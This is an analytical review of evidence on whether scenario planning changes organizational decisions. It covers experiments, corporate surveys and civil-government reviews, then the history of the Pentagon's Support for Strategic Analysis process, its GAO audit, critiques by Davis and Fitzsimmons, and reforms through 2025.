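Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, ran full scenario exercises in four organizations because a real exercise can take months, while a laboratory session lasts only an hour or two. Staff chose the uncertainties, the researchers wrote the scenarios, and staff commented on how plausible, challenging and relevant the drafts were. After revisions, participants rated their current strategies against each scenario. At the start and about four months later, 42 participants completed a survey on how well their organization sets strategy, perceives change, tests responses and implements them.

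Average scores on the four 0-to-6 scales changed by only 0.06 to 0.11 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The article lists an effect size of 0.51 for the implementation scale, which would be moderate, but the average change and standard deviation in the same row give only about 0.15. The team had calculated that it needed 45 participants and fell slightly short. Even so, the confidence intervals make an average change larger than a third of a point unlikely.

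This is good evidence that participants did not quickly come to see their organization as more agile, but weak evidence about agility itself, because they completed the second survey at the end of the last workshop, before they could act on anything. A good exercise might even lower the scores by showing staff how slowly their organization reacts.

Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, also studied four companies and did find that participants shifted toward more intuitive decision-making. It is unclear whether a ministry should want this. Intuition can help an experienced official spot a pattern that does not show up in a spreadsheet. But according to a summary by Chermack and colleagues, Eugene Sadler-Smith and Ashley Metz warn in an article that expert intuition can also reinforce business as usual, which scenarios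 are supposed to disrupt.

The other studies of this kind are mostly small. Balarezo and Nielsen describe a 2006 study of nine people that linked scenarios to better perceptions of organizational learning. Another, by Christopher Zegras and Lisa Rayle, found no evidence that participants' views had changed. Two more studies with positive results, one on mental models and one on learning culture, both report 129 participants and share an author, so they may not be independent. None of these studies shows that an organization made a different decision. Balarezo and Nielsen conclude that the evidence does not support the usual claims that scenarios change how people think, and they call the field "Populist Science", meaning research with high practical relevance but little rigor.

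### What companies say in surveys

Surveys reach many more institutions than experiments do and can cover the results that executives care about. Rohrbeck and Schwarz (2013), in *The value contribution of strategic foresight*, surveyed 77 large multinational firms about the value they got from foresight, which includes trend-spotting and technology scanning as well as scenarios. The firms reported several benefits, including acting earlier than their competitors. According to a summary by Future Screening (2013), 42 percent of top performers fully agreed that foresight reduced uncertainty, helped them spot opportunities and threats, and encouraged conversation about strategy, compared with 21 to 23 percent of medium performers and 6 to 25 percent of low performers.

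The gap between strong and weak firms would appear if foresight worked, but also if managers at successful firms viewed everything their firm did more favorably. Even among the top performers, most did not fully agree. Because the survey took place at one point in time, it cannot show whether foresight led to success or successful firms could afford more foresight.

A follow-up study, *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018), dealt with the problem of timing. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum first measured how mature each company's foresight was, then looked at its financial results seven years later. The sample was 70 large European companies, according to *Corporate foresight improves company performance*, a summary from Rohrbeck's business school, Aarhus BSS. "Vigilant" companies, whose foresight matched their needs, grew at a rate 200 percent higher than the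 average, or three times as fast.

This is the best survey evidence that foresight increases profits, because later profits can't have caused earlier foresight and the study did not rely on managers' opinions of their own results. But a well-run company probably has good foresight, good engineers and good accountants, and any of these could explain its growth. The number of vigilant companies was also small. Aarhus BSS says only one in five companies prepared strategically for changes in the market, which would be about 14 of the 70, so one or two very successful companies could have raised the average a lot. The study also measured foresight as a whole, so a company could have scored well without writing any scenarios.

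Executives are less enthusiastic when asked about scenarios themselves. *The value of strategic foresight*, from NIM, a market research institute in Nuremberg, reports on interviews with 400 senior executives at large European and American companies. Only a third rated their organization's scenario reports as helpful for their decisions. This finding deserves more weight than the flattering results, because the executives had no obvious reason to belittle their own companies' work. It concerns written reports, though, and people who helped write scenarios may get more out of them than people who receive the finished report.

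Self-reports of success are harder to interpret. *Corporate foresight*, an article on how companies' foresight changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, cites a survey by Fabian Buder in which companies with more mature foresight reported feeling less affected by the pandemic. This doesn't show that they lost less money. The same executive may also have rated both the company's foresight and the damage, so optimistic executives could have produced the correlation even if scenarios didn't help.

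Survey results also depend on who answers. The World Economic Forum's *Strategic foresight for business success* (2024) describes another survey, of 400 companies with at least 10,000 employees each. The respondents were top executives or people who reported directly to them, and most of the companies had foresight activities. We can learn little from this survey about small firms, and nothing about firms that planned badly and went bankrupt. Someone who runs a foresight program also has more reason to complete a survey about it than someone who closed one down. Suppose that 200 companies use scenarios and that these changed a decision at 60 of them. If half of those 60 reply to a survey but only a fifth of the other 140 do, the researcher will receive 30 positive answers out of 58 and report a success rate of 52 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent.

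Reviewers have interpreted a 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis in different ways. The study compared companies that did and did not use scenarios in two British industries, water supply and information technology consulting. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 works on scenarios, says the study found a benefit because scenario use was associated with higher profits and returns on capital. Balarezo and Nielsen call the support mild and the results tenuous, and note that scenario users did worse on some non-financial measures. Phadnis and colleagues object that stronger firms may be more likely to use scenarios. There may also be a bias in the other direction, since companies tend to adopt scenarios when their markets become unpredictable. By 1981, after a decade of oil shocks, 38 percent of the Fortune 1000 reported using them. Scenarios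 could therefore look useless in a survey because the companies that adopted them had the hardest problems.

### Scenarios in civil government

Defense ministries have more in common with other government departments than with companies, because they don't make a profit and many people have a say in what they do. The European Environment Agency commissioned researchers at RAND to review how scenarios influence public policy. They found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people make about scenarios. The few studies that evaluated effectiveness generally found scenarios useful, but hardly any compared organizations that used them with organizations that didn't. None had thoroughly tested whether organizations that used scenarios to find robust strategies did better afterward.

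The uses that the review found were mostly indirect. A comparison of four exercises on global environmental change suggested that researchers mainly used climate scenarios as inputs to more modeling, though the scenarios could also help to frame public debate. A broader review of foresight found that it had limited relevance to practical decisions. At workshops for a California water agency, managers and other participants came to understand the challenge of climate change better and changed their views on how to respond. This case is the most encouraging, but the effect, as in the transportation workshops, was a change in what people thought during the exercise.

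Axel Volkery, who managed the review for the agency, and Teresa Ribeiro, who helped guide it, published an article on scenarios in public policy the same year. They too found mostly indirect uses, such as agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials take up. For example, a climate scenario might get flooding onto a cabinet's agenda without affecting whether the cabinet builds a barrier. The article and the review should not count as independent findings, because the same people were involved in both. Balarezo and Nielsen also cite Volkery and Ribeiro for a less welcome kind of agenda-setting, in which powerful people use scenarios to promote what they already wanted.

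Several obstacles are specific to government. A company's planners usually know which executives they are working for, but an environmental scenario may concern half a dozen departments with conflicting aims, none of which is clearly the client. Officials dealing with this year's crisis have little time for 2050, and no scenario method can fix that. Agreement may also be superficial. The European Environment Agency describes a study of the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, where staff held three contradictory interpretations of the two axes that defined their scenarios. They went ahead anyway, and the project's publications treated the axes inconsistently.

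Scenario sets can also fail before they reach an official. According to the review, a 1999 study for the Hart-Rudman Commission on American national security found that all 20 earlier sets of security scenarios it examined tended to extrapolate current concerns. Another study found that only half of 22 scenario exercises included any sudden break with the past, and that none of those based on computer models did. If a set lacks coverage and challenge, a finding that it had no influence is weak evidence of what a better set might have done.

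Researchers have not filled the gap since 2009. Goodspeed's framework for evaluating urban scenario planning covers effects on individuals, organizations and whole places, which would improve on asking participants whether they enjoyed the workshop. But Goodspeed tested it only in interviews with five professionals from three projects. Chermack and colleagues cite a 2025 study of environmental governance by Galang and others, in which scenario planning changed what participants saw as important and increased their trust in one another. Trust is still an effect on participants, though it could matter a good deal when departments have to share a budget.

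### Where the studies agree and clash

The next table compares the main studies with the five steps of impact: reading a scenario set (1), citing it (2), using it in deliberation (3), changing the choice (4) and getting a better result (5).

| Study | Comparison | Main finding | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phadnis and colleagues | Same experts before and after | Advice changed, average confidence did not | 3, with signs of 4 for individuals |
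| Meissner and Wulf | Other planning tools | Less framing bias | None, because no institution was deciding |
| Chermack and colleagues (2019) | Same staff before and after | No change in perceived agility | 3 |
| Rohrbeck and Schwarz | Firms at one point in time | Managers report benefits | 3, by managers' own account |
| Rohrbeck and Kum | Foresight, then later results | Vigilant firms grew faster | A correlation with 5, but no evidence on 4 |
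| European Environment Agency | Review of 52 works | Mostly awareness and framing | 3 |

Both the experiments and the policy reviews show that scenarios can change what people think and talk about, at least for a while. But confidence rose in one experiment, fell in another and stayed level among the transportation experts. The simplest explanation is that a story that supports what people already believe makes them surer, while a set that contradicts their beliefs makes them less sure. Scenarios would then have no general effect on confidence, and the average change would depend on who read which ones.

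The results on flexibility and agility are compatible, since someone can prefer to keep money in reserve and still think their organization is slow. The results on performance conflict more seriously. The seven-year study found a large advantage for companies with good foresight, while Balarezo and Nielsen found no reliable link between scenarios and performance. The skeptics have the better case on scenarios specifically, because a large financial benefit from scenarios would have to come through different decisions, and hardly anyone has documented those decisions.

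### Why trials are rare

Medical researchers would settle such a dispute with a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, but scenario researchers can rarely run one with real institutions. Derbyshire and colleagues cite a count of 23 ways to create scenarios, and even exercises that use the same method will differ in topic, participants and facilitator, so a trial of one exercise may be a poor guide to the next. The results of a decision about a port or a submarine appear decades later, after many other things have affected them. Companies often keep their strategies secret. An institution that pays for scenarios also wants its best people to take part, so it will not assign half of them to a control group.

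Sample size is also a problem. If researchers repeated the federal transportation workshop as a proper trial, with one choice per person, they would need roughly 170 people with scenarios and 170 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 65 to 50 percent in support for the least flexible option. A large ministry could find that many officers. But to study the decisions of institutions rather than individuals, the researchers would need about 340 institutions, and there are fewer than 200 countries.

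Some people in the field oppose trials altogether. They argue that a scenario exercise involves many steps and a lot of conversation, so testing one part in a laboratory removes whatever makes it work. Derbyshire and colleagues recount that a room of prominent practitioners was hostile to a researcher who urged them to use scientific methods. They answer the objection by comparing scenario exercises to medicine, where doctors may combine drugs with social support and still test each separately. They also recommend repeating the idea of an experiment in varied settings instead of copying it exactly. That is sensible for scenarios, but it lets defenders of scenario methods blame any disappointing result on the setting. Derbyshire and colleagues limit this excuse by saying that a genuine effect should show up more often than not.

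### Borrowing from medicine

Phadnis's *Evaluating effects of scenario planning* argues that medical researchers have faced similar difficulties and found ways around them. It proposes 13 approaches to evaluating scenarios, each modeled on a method of studying medical treatments. The main change would be to stop treating the randomized trial as the only alternative to anecdotes. The National Library of Medicine explains that randomized trials are better at proving causes in well-defined circumstances, while studies that use patient records may better reflect ordinary practice.

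Some of these designs would suit a defense ministry. The easiest is a trial in which everyone reads the scenarios, but at randomly assigned times. On a planning course, a randomly chosen half of the officers could divide up a mock budget before reading a scenario set, and the other half after reading it. Comparing the two groups would show the effect of the scenarios without asking anyone the same questions twice. To separate that effect from the effect of simply thinking harder, the first group could spend the same amount of time on an ordinary briefing before dividing up the budget. The ministry would learn whether the set changes individual officers' choices, but not whether it changes the minister's.

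A case-control study starts with an outcome and looks back for possible causes. To test whether a chemical causes a disease, doctors compare people who have the disease with similar people who don't, and check how many in each group were exposed to the chemical. A defense historian could take 30 weapons programs that a ministry sharply changed and 30 similar ones that it left alone, then check how many in each group had done badly in an earlier scenario. If the changed programs had done badly much more often, that would be some evidence that the scenarios influenced the ministry's decisions. It would not be proof, because obvious defects could cause a program both to fail in the scenarios and to lose its funding.

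A registry would cost least. The ministry would record every scenario exercise when it began, including the decision it was meant to inform and what the leaders preferred at the time, and return to the entry two and five years later. This would provide the dated record of leaders' preferences that was missing at Shell. The registry would also include exercises that changed nothing, which planners have little reason to write up and researchers can otherwise seldom count.

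## The Pentagon's joint scenario process since 2002

From 2002 until about 2017, the Pentagon ran a formal process intended to give all the military services the same scenarios to plan from. Its founders called it the Analytic Agenda, and in 2010 the Pentagon renamed it Support for Strategic Analysis, or SSA. A participant, a RAND researcher and government auditors have each examined it, and they broadly agree that SSA helped the services work out the details of weapons programs but had little effect on the biggest choices about strategy and the size of the force.

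### Why the Pentagon set it up

During the 1990s, each service used its own scenarios, threat estimates and computer models to work out what forces it needed, and tended to conclude that it needed the forces it already preferred. If the Navy asked for more ships and the Air Force for more fighters, the defense secretary had no common basis for choosing between them, and meetings got stuck on whose assumptions were right. *Defense Strategy* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, attributes this history to Pentagon officials. They traced Support for Strategic Analysis (SSA) to the frustration of Donald Rumsfeld, who became defense secretary in 2001.

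The founders had two other problems in mind, as Michael Fitzsimmons explains in the U.S. Army War College monograph. One was the heavy reliance on pairing Iraq with North Korea. The other was that senior leaders had little say in the scenarios behind the budget and little knowledge of them. The founders therefore planned to write common scenarios centrally, cover a wider range of missions and assumptions, and have senior leaders choose and approve the results. They did not want to dictate assumptions, so analysts could start from the common scenario and depart from it.

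### From a story to a database

Three offices shared the work. Each made one product, and each product was more detailed than the one before.

| Product | Made by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Defense planning scenario | The defense secretary's policy office | The threat, American aims, the broad approach and the main assumptions |
| Concept of operations | The Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | How American forces would fight, and the major units they would use |
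| Detailed view, or "analytic baseline" | Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), the secretary's office for analyzing costs and programs | The numbers and types of units needed, with data for computer models |

Suppose the scenario was a blockade of an ally's main port. The policy office would describe the crisis, state the US aim of reopening the port, and list the allies helping. The Joint Staff would decide how many carriers and fighter squadrons to send and what they would do. CAPE would then specify the supporting units and other inputs needed to simulate the whole campaign on a computer. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied data on the enemy, and the services contributed at every stage. Each service then used the finished package in its own analysis of what to buy.

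This sequence made it easy to lose sight of uncertainty, as *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* (Davis, 2016), a RAND study that Congress had called for, explains. The policy office's scenario described many difficulties and ways the conflict could go. The concept of operations followed a single path through them, and the detailed view turned that path into precise inputs. Anyone who wanted to change an important assumption, such as the amount of warning, might need a new concept of operations and new data, so few people tried.

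The policy office saw the danger early, and in 2002 and 2003 it tried to make analysts explore many versions of each type of scenario, with different warning times, enemy aims and intervals between wars. The analysts replied that this was not feasible, because experienced officers would have to write a new concept of operations for each version. The policy office gave up, and the Joint Staff went on writing one careful concept for one version, along with a long list of its assumptions. Over the following years SSA covered more types of war, but it seldom tested how much the results changed across versions of the same type.

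### Growth to 2010

SSA's managers kept trying to correct its faults, but fixing one sometimes made another worse. In 2005 the policy office shortened its scenarios because the detail encouraged false precision and put off senior leaders. It also stopped listing alternative settings for the main variables, since analysts had not been using them. Some participants saw this as giving up, because varying the assumptions had been a large part of the purpose. In 2006, SSA's managers began taking the choice of scenarios to a committee headed by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They also built a new library of smaller operations, such as counterterrorism and training foreign forces.

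The Integrated Security Constructs came next and were the most ambitious of SSA's scenario sets. They described three alternative futures, each with a different combination of wars and smaller operations spread over a decade. Planners could see which operations overlapped and whether the same units would have to be in two places at once. The constructs also distinguished the forces commanders would prefer from those they could realistically expect if several wars broke out together. The Pentagon based the force-planning construct in its 2010 defense review on these sets. By some accounts, SSA's influence peaked around then.

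### CAPE withdraws

In 2011 Christine Fox, the director of CAPE, stopped the office's work on detailed views and disbanded its campaign analysis team, which simulated whole wars. (GAO dates the end of the detailed views to 2012.) Fox wanted to use the staff elsewhere, and she and others doubted that the work was worth its cost. The models depended on so many assumptions that even the people who ran them could not fully understand the results. Many officials believed that the services used the complexity to justify programs they had already chosen.

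Davis interviewed more than 30 current and former officials and analysts and found them sharply divided over Fox's decision. Supporters of the decision complained that a scenario and its baseline could take 18 months to build, and that nobody could then quickly answer a "what if" question. Some briefers, asked to explain a result, reportedly replied that this was what the model said. Opponents pointed out that the services had lost the common data they used to compare weapons. Some senior officials in the secretary's own office also thought that only a detailed campaign analysis could show whether the forces on hand could carry out the strategy.

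These positions are compatible. A model can be useless to a secretary who wants to compare five strategies in an afternoon and still be useful to an engineer who needs to know how many missiles a ship will fire in a week. But after CAPE withdrew, nobody replaced the old joint analysis with a faster kind. Shortly after the 2014 defense review, Arthur Barber, one of the Navy's most senior analysts, wrote that the joint process had gone backward. He thought officials too often made big decisions using one service's analysis, or none.

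Deputy Secretary Robert Work tried to revive SSA in 2014, without lasting success. Joint Staff officials told GAO that they stopped producing concepts of operations through SSA in 2015, and in 2017 the Joint Staff disbanded the team that had written them. *Joint Force Operating Scenarios* (Spaeder, Adams and colleagues, 2021), an account by four planners with Marine Corps backgrounds, describes one final plan from 2017 that was never approved. By early 2018, an official had told Fitzsimmons that SSA had "completely unraveled". The three lead offices eventually agreed to dissolve the process and cancel the directive behind it.

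### The 2012 Defense Strategic Guidance

Fitzsimmons's main evidence that SSA failed to influence strategy comes from the Pentagon's budget decisions in 2011. In April, President Barack Obama told the department to find another $400 billion in savings over ten years, and in August the Budget Control Act set a slightly higher target. Leaders had to decide which missions the country could still afford and which forces would carry them out. The Integrated Security Constructs were new, covered the full range of missions and had been built to inform such decisions.

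Defense Secretary Robert Gates began a Comprehensive Review that spring. CAPE and the Joint Staff's force structure directorate produced what were in effect competing analyses. Both offices helped to run SSA and knew its scenarios well, but neither used them. Their leaders deliberately chose to work from current war plans and data on ongoing American operations, because they thought these were a better basis for deciding on future forces.

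The two analyses did not fully persuade the department's leaders. In the fall Ashton Carter, the new deputy secretary, set up a Strategic Choices Working Group under the Joint Staff and the policy office. The policy office had argued for SSA's scenarios during the earlier review, and now it had a better chance to promote them. Even so, their use increased only slightly. Fitzsimmons gives four reasons:

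- Many participants, especially the commanders responsible for current operations, still thought in terms of the wars they might have to fight now.
- Many openly doubted that the SSA scenarios were valid.
- Some senior leaders wanted to discuss new hypothetical conflicts that were in neither the war plans nor SSA.
- The constructs were too complicated for a series of meetings among a couple of dozen busy people.

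The group's work ended in a tabletop wargame chaired by the secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Staff drew the wargame's scenarios from several sources, including SSA. By then it was November, and the department had to finish its budget and start writing the new strategy, which it published in January 2012 as the Defense Strategic Guidance. Fitzsimmons concludes that SSA had "not much" influence on the budget and the strategy.

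Some of the officials who rejected the scenarios saw them as products of bargaining among the services, others as unrealistic inventions of the policy office, and others as speculative and inferior war plans. Fitzsimmons also notes that Gates signed none of the three documents setting out the constructs and left them to his deputy. That alone is weak evidence, since secretaries delegate many things. The choice made by CAPE and the Joint Staff is much stronger evidence, because ignorance or lack of time cannot explain it.

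However, senior leaders still used scenarios. They asked for new ones and spent their last session playing through several. They rejected a large stock of scenarios that other people had written earlier for many purposes. On the ladder of impact, scenarios of some kind reached the third step, deliberation, but SSA's own products barely did.

Fitzsimmons took part in this work, as a staff member in the secretary's office and as a consultant to it. His account of 2011 rests mainly on what he saw, with corrections from other participants. More than a dozen current and former officials, including Fox, gave him interviews or comments for the monograph. Outsiders cannot check his account against minutes, and someone who attended different meetings might remember the scenarios having more influence. But Fitzsimmons wants the Pentagon to use scenarios more, so he had no obvious reason to understate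 what they achieved.

### Why programs were easier to serve than strategy

Fitzsimmons concludes that SSA did better at supporting "capability and program development" than "strategy and force structure development". An official working on a program might ask how far a new missile has to fly. Answering that takes a lot of detail about the enemy and the other weapons in use, and relying on approved intelligence and doctrine makes the program easier to defend. A secretary deciding whether to give up army brigades to buy submarines needs to consider many different futures, use rough estimates and be free to question doctrine, and may need an answer next week.

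SSA was well suited to the missile question because its data were detailed and every service had helped to produce them, so a program office could cite them without starting a new argument about assumptions. The same features made SSA less suited to the submarine question. All four services told GAO that they needed SSA's scenarios and concepts for their programs and budgets. This supports Fitzsimmons's view and shows that the services used the scenarios and concepts, but it doesn't show that using them changed what the services bought.

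Writing scenarios by committee also made them cautious. If the Army and the Marines both wanted a mission, the concept of operations might give part of it to each. If a swarm of drones was the best way to destroy a target but current doctrine did not cover swarms, the writers had to choose another method. *Challenges in Using Scenario Planning for Defense Strategy* (Fitzsimmons 2018) treats this problem as one of six dilemmas with no simple solution. Open collaboration discourages new ideas, but without it the services would not have contributed their expertise or accepted the results.

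SSA's wide coverage was an achievement, but it may also have made it harder for a defense secretary to refuse any of the services' programs. Fitzsimmons cites Arnold Kanter's study of how secretaries bargained with the services in the 1950s and 1960s. President Eisenhower's strategy relied heavily on nuclear weapons, so a service that wanted more conventional forces had to attack the strategy itself. President Kennedy's strategy called for a flexible response to many kinds of threat, so every service could argue that its favorite program added flexibility. Fitzsimmons sees the same pattern in recent strategies that call for the military to prepare for everything.

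Fitzsimmons would split the process in two. The Joint Staff would write detailed scenarios for programs, basing many of them on current war plans with updated threats and capabilities. The policy office would adapt these or invent others whenever a strategic question came up, without needing formal approval. He answers the objection that war plans would pull attention toward the near term by saying that this already happens, and that commanders might be less hostile to scenarios based on their own plans.

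This would make the strategic scenarios faster to write and probably bolder, but people might still not believe them. In 2011 officials dismissed SSA's scenarios partly as inventions of the policy office, even though other offices had helped to write and approve them. That criticism could be made more fairly of scenarios that the policy office wrote alone. The proposal would probably work only if the secretary or deputy secretary had personally asked for the scenarios.

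### GAO's audit

GAO conducted its audit from August 2017 to February 2019 and published the findings, without classified details, in March 2019 as GAO-19-385. The auditors compared SSA with the Pentagon's written objectives for it. They reviewed guidance, examined the products made since 2012, looked at examples of the services' analyses, and interviewed officials from the three lead offices and all four services. This was a good way to find out whether SSA worked as intended, but it could not show what the Pentagon would have bought without SSA, and GAO did not try to estimate that.

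The auditors found that the scenario library was out of date. It had no detailed view for any of the threats, and in March 2018 the Joint Staff had retired all the concepts of operations because they were outdated or did not fit the new defense strategy. CAPE and Joint Staff officials said that building and approving the detailed view for a single scenario had taken one to two years. After CAPE stopped producing detailed views, the services still wanted the information for their models, so some of it moved into the concepts of operations and slowed their production too. Services also updated old concepts on their own, so their analyses no longer had a common basis.

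GAO also found that the services generally kept the forces they had already planned and did not ask whether a different force would do better. Officials from the lead offices said services had used their role in writing the products to make sure their favored forces were included. The services also did little sensitivity analysis on important assumptions. All four, for example, tended to assume their units would be highly ready when a war began, although they were reporting readiness problems they expected to take at least four years to fix.

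The services have an incentive to avoid testing smaller forces. If the Army finds that a smaller force would be enough, it may lose money, while a service that never ran such a test keeps its budget. Officials told GAO that services were reluctant to do or share this kind of work because it might lead to cuts in their forces. They also said that existing commitments, such as salaries and contracts, left little of the budget to change and that they had few analysts to spare. Spaeder and colleagues, who are on the services' side, defend starting from the planned force because analysts need a fixed point for comparison. But they admit that the services then failed to explore alternatives because they did not trust how others would use the results in budget disputes.

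One exception, from the Air Force's 2019 budget request, shows what the missing analysis might have achieved. The service tested how risk would change with different rates of buying F-35 fighters and different spending on munitions and base defense. It found that it could reduce risk if it held F-35 purchases steady instead of increasing them and spent the savings on munitions. The analysis was relevant to decisions because it identified a better use for the same money. Service officials said they typically did such work only when senior leaders told them to.

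GAO also found that nobody compared forces across the services, although this had been a central purpose of SSA. At the time, the Navy wanted to enlarge its fleet by as much as 25 percent and the Air Force wanted 24 percent more squadrons. A joint analysis could have shown which expansion would do more to win a particular war, but the Pentagon had no body or routine process for it. Officials made some comparisons during the annual budget review, which was too rushed and narrow for large trade-offs. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs had written in 2016 that wars and major budget cuts, not SSA, had caused the large shifts in resources since the Cold War.

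The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations but disputed parts of its account. It argued that SSA was fundamentally sound but poorly implemented, and that the services routinely did sensitivity analysis for their own use. GAO replied that important assumptions remained untested. The services may well have known more than they shared, but a secretary cannot use an analysis that a service keeps to itself. The Pentagon had also tried to reform SSA in 2014 and 2016 without success, so it is reasonable to suspect that the design, and not just the implementation, gave people the wrong incentives.

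### Davis's scores and his alternative

Davis had reached a similar verdict three years earlier. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 9 (excellent), he gave SSA a 5 for the expertise it provided in 2011 and a 4 for 2016. He gave its support for high-level analysis a 3 and then a 2, and its direct help to top decision-makers a 2, though that had never been its main job. Davis calls these scores subjective. He was more positive about the working relationships SSA had created. Everyone he interviewed agreed that it had helped people in different services learn about one another's forces, and this made later joint studies easier.

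Davis nevertheless advised against simply restoring what CAPE had cut, because that would recreate a system known to be inadequate. He wanted analysts to replace each detailed baseline with a "spanning set", a small group of simple cases that strain a force in different ways. They would run a simple model across many combinations of conditions, much as in scenario discovery, and mark each result as a probable win, a probable loss or uncertain.

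For example, suppose a country has 4 brigades near a threatened border and can bring in one more for every 4 days of warning. Assume it will probably win if it has at least half as many brigades as the attacker and probably lose if it has fewer than a third as many.

| Warning | 10 attacking brigades | 15 attacking brigades | 20 attacking brigades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days (5 defending) | win | uncertain | loss |
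| 12 days (7 defending) | win | uncertain | uncertain |
| 24 days (10 defending) | win | win | win |

An old-style baseline might have covered only 24 days of warning and 15 attacking brigades, and the plan would have looked fine. Davis argues that there is no single worst case to add, because an enemy that attacks with little warning has also had little time to mobilize. If 20 brigades need 12 days to assemble, the useful tests are 15 brigades after 4 days of warning and 20 brigades after 12, rather than the worst box of 20 brigades after 4.

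If the country doubled the speed of its transport, it would have 10 brigades after 12 days, enough to win against 20. But it would have only 6 after 4 days, and the result against 15 would still be uncertain. With 3 more brigades stationed near the border, it would win in both tests. A ministry that tested only the larger attack might therefore buy the transport and remain exposed to the smaller one.

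This analysis is quick because it is simple, but for the same reason it can easily mislead. The table leaves out air power, allies and morale, and it relies on someone's judgment that half as many brigades would be enough. Davis would use detailed studies to check and supplement the simple models. He had promoted this style of analysis for decades, so his recommendation is unsurprising, but the Pentagon's experience with large models gives him a strong argument. Its last major attempt to build one, the Joint Warfare System, took an estimated 500 person-years over ten years, and the department almost never used it for its intended purpose.

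To connect the analysis to decisions, Davis proposed a small task force led jointly by CAPE and the policy office. It would help the secretary make the initial choices about strategy and budget, whereas SSA had started only after the strategy was settled. This addresses the problem of 2011 more directly than Fitzsimmons's plan, because the analysts would work for the secretary, who makes the choices. It would also depend on the secretary's interest, and Davis warned that half-measures could be worse than doing nothing.

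Davis, Fitzsimmons and GAO agree that SSA's products were too detailed and that its analysts did too little to vary their assumptions. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because Davis gave Fitzsimmons comments or an interview, at least four officials helped both men, and GAO interviewed people from the same offices. But GAO's auditors could see the state of the library for themselves, so the evidence of retired concepts and missing detailed views does not depend on anyone's memory.

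### Scenarios written by the services

While the three lead offices looked for a replacement, the services made their own. From January to June 2019, planners from the services and Special Operations Command wrote a joint concept of operations based on one of the policy office's scenarios. They called it a Joint Force Operating Scenario and finished a second one in December 2020. The two took six and nine months, compared with the 12 to 18 months that a concept of operations had usually taken under SSA. The services could vote, while the policy office, the Joint Staff and CAPE could only take part in the discussion. This was a considerable change, because civilian officials had created SSA partly to stop the services from choosing convenient assumptions.

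Spaeder and colleagues report that the Marine Corps ran five wargames with the first scenario to support Force Design 2030, its plan to reorganize. The scenario clearly reached the third step, and the Marine Corps changed its forces dramatically, but it is much less clear that the scenario caused the change. In July 2019, only a month after the planners finished the scenario, the commandant, David Berger, published the guidance that led to the reorganization. Spaeder and colleagues also describe how the scenario was adapted to the new Marine Corps, which suggests that much of the influence ran from the decision to the scenario. The games may still have shaped the details of the reorganization.

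### The reforms of 2021 and 2022

In August 2019 CAPE also hired the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the government, to assess the quality of analysis across the department. Levine, Cox and colleagues published the study as *Improving the Quality and Use of Analysts and Analytics*. In April 2021 the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, ordered that an Analysis Working Group be created to guide this work. Hicks knew the history well, having written about the 2010 force-planning construct and given Fitzsimmons input for his monograph.

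In February 2022 Hicks approved a set of standards that the group had developed. They dealt with many of GAO's complaints:

- A joint campaign analysis should include at least one case based on a common starting point, and analysts should add cases that differ from it.
- Analysts should present several options instead of a single recommendation.
- They must test how results change if new technology performs better or worse than expected.
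- Anyone asking the secretary or deputy secretary for a strategic decision must point out the main assumptions and limitations of the analysis.

The working group may also give its own assessment of any analysis that goes to the secretary, the deputy secretary or the Deputy's Management Action Group. The Management Action Group is the department's main body for management decisions, including budgets, and is supposed to meet about once a week under the Department of Defense's *Governance Structure for Deputy Secretary Managed Processes* (2021). SSA's scenarios had rarely come up in discussions at that level. An analyst who could tell those leaders that a service's study was unsound might have real influence.

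GAO judged these steps sufficient and now lists all three of its recommendations as "Closed – Implemented". The recommendations were that the Pentagon settle on common products and update them, require the services to explore alternatives, and establish a way to make joint comparisons. GAO acknowledges that the 2022 memo does not explicitly require anyone to keep the products up to date, though the policy office had updated its main scenarios by then. The rule on sensitivity analysis also seems narrower than the problem. As GAO describes it, analysts have to vary the performance of new technology, but a service that assumes its units will be fully ready may only have to state that assumption.

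GAO closes a recommendation when it is satisfied with the agency's response, whether or not any decision has changed. By 2016 Pentagon leaders had already given analysts sensible guidance, telling them to use common starting points, explore new approaches and test important assumptions, but GAO then found that the services mostly had not followed it. A service could also follow the 2022 standards without changing its plans by presenting its preferred force alongside two alternatives that nobody would choose.

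There is some evidence that the new rules spread. In a policy directive, the Department of the Air Force (2023) told its analysts to document any departures from the starting points as "excursions". This requirement makes it easier to see what a study has changed, but it concerns how analysts write up their work. The working group's assessments would be better evidence of influence on decisions, since they should show what a service wanted before the leaders decided.

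### After the joint requirements system

In August 2025 the Pentagon abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), one of the main joint processes that SSA had been meant to support. The department had used JCIDS to agree on what new weapons had to be able to do, and Fitzsimmons had placed it among the program decisions that SSA served best. On August 20 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, gave the department 120 days to close it and returned the job of setting requirements to the services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

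Few people defended the old system. A proposed requirement could spend more than 800 days in it, and Mark Gunzinger, a former Pentagon official, said that the services' vice chiefs had come to approve one another's requests in exchange for approval of their own. This is much like the bargaining that weakened SSA's scenarios. But returning requirements to the services restores some of the conditions of the 1990s, when each service could choose the assumptions that favored its programs.

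A new joint structure is supposed to limit this. A council of the vice chiefs, led by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, will rank the military's "Key Operational Problems" every year. A new board under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman will select some of them for analysis and recommend funding for promising solutions. The director of CAPE and the head of the Joint Staff's force structure directorate serve as the board's executive secretaries. Their offices chose war plans over SSA's scenarios in 2011 and later withdrew from SSA. Gunzinger complained that the order did not mention the policy office, which writes both the defense strategy and the planning scenarios.

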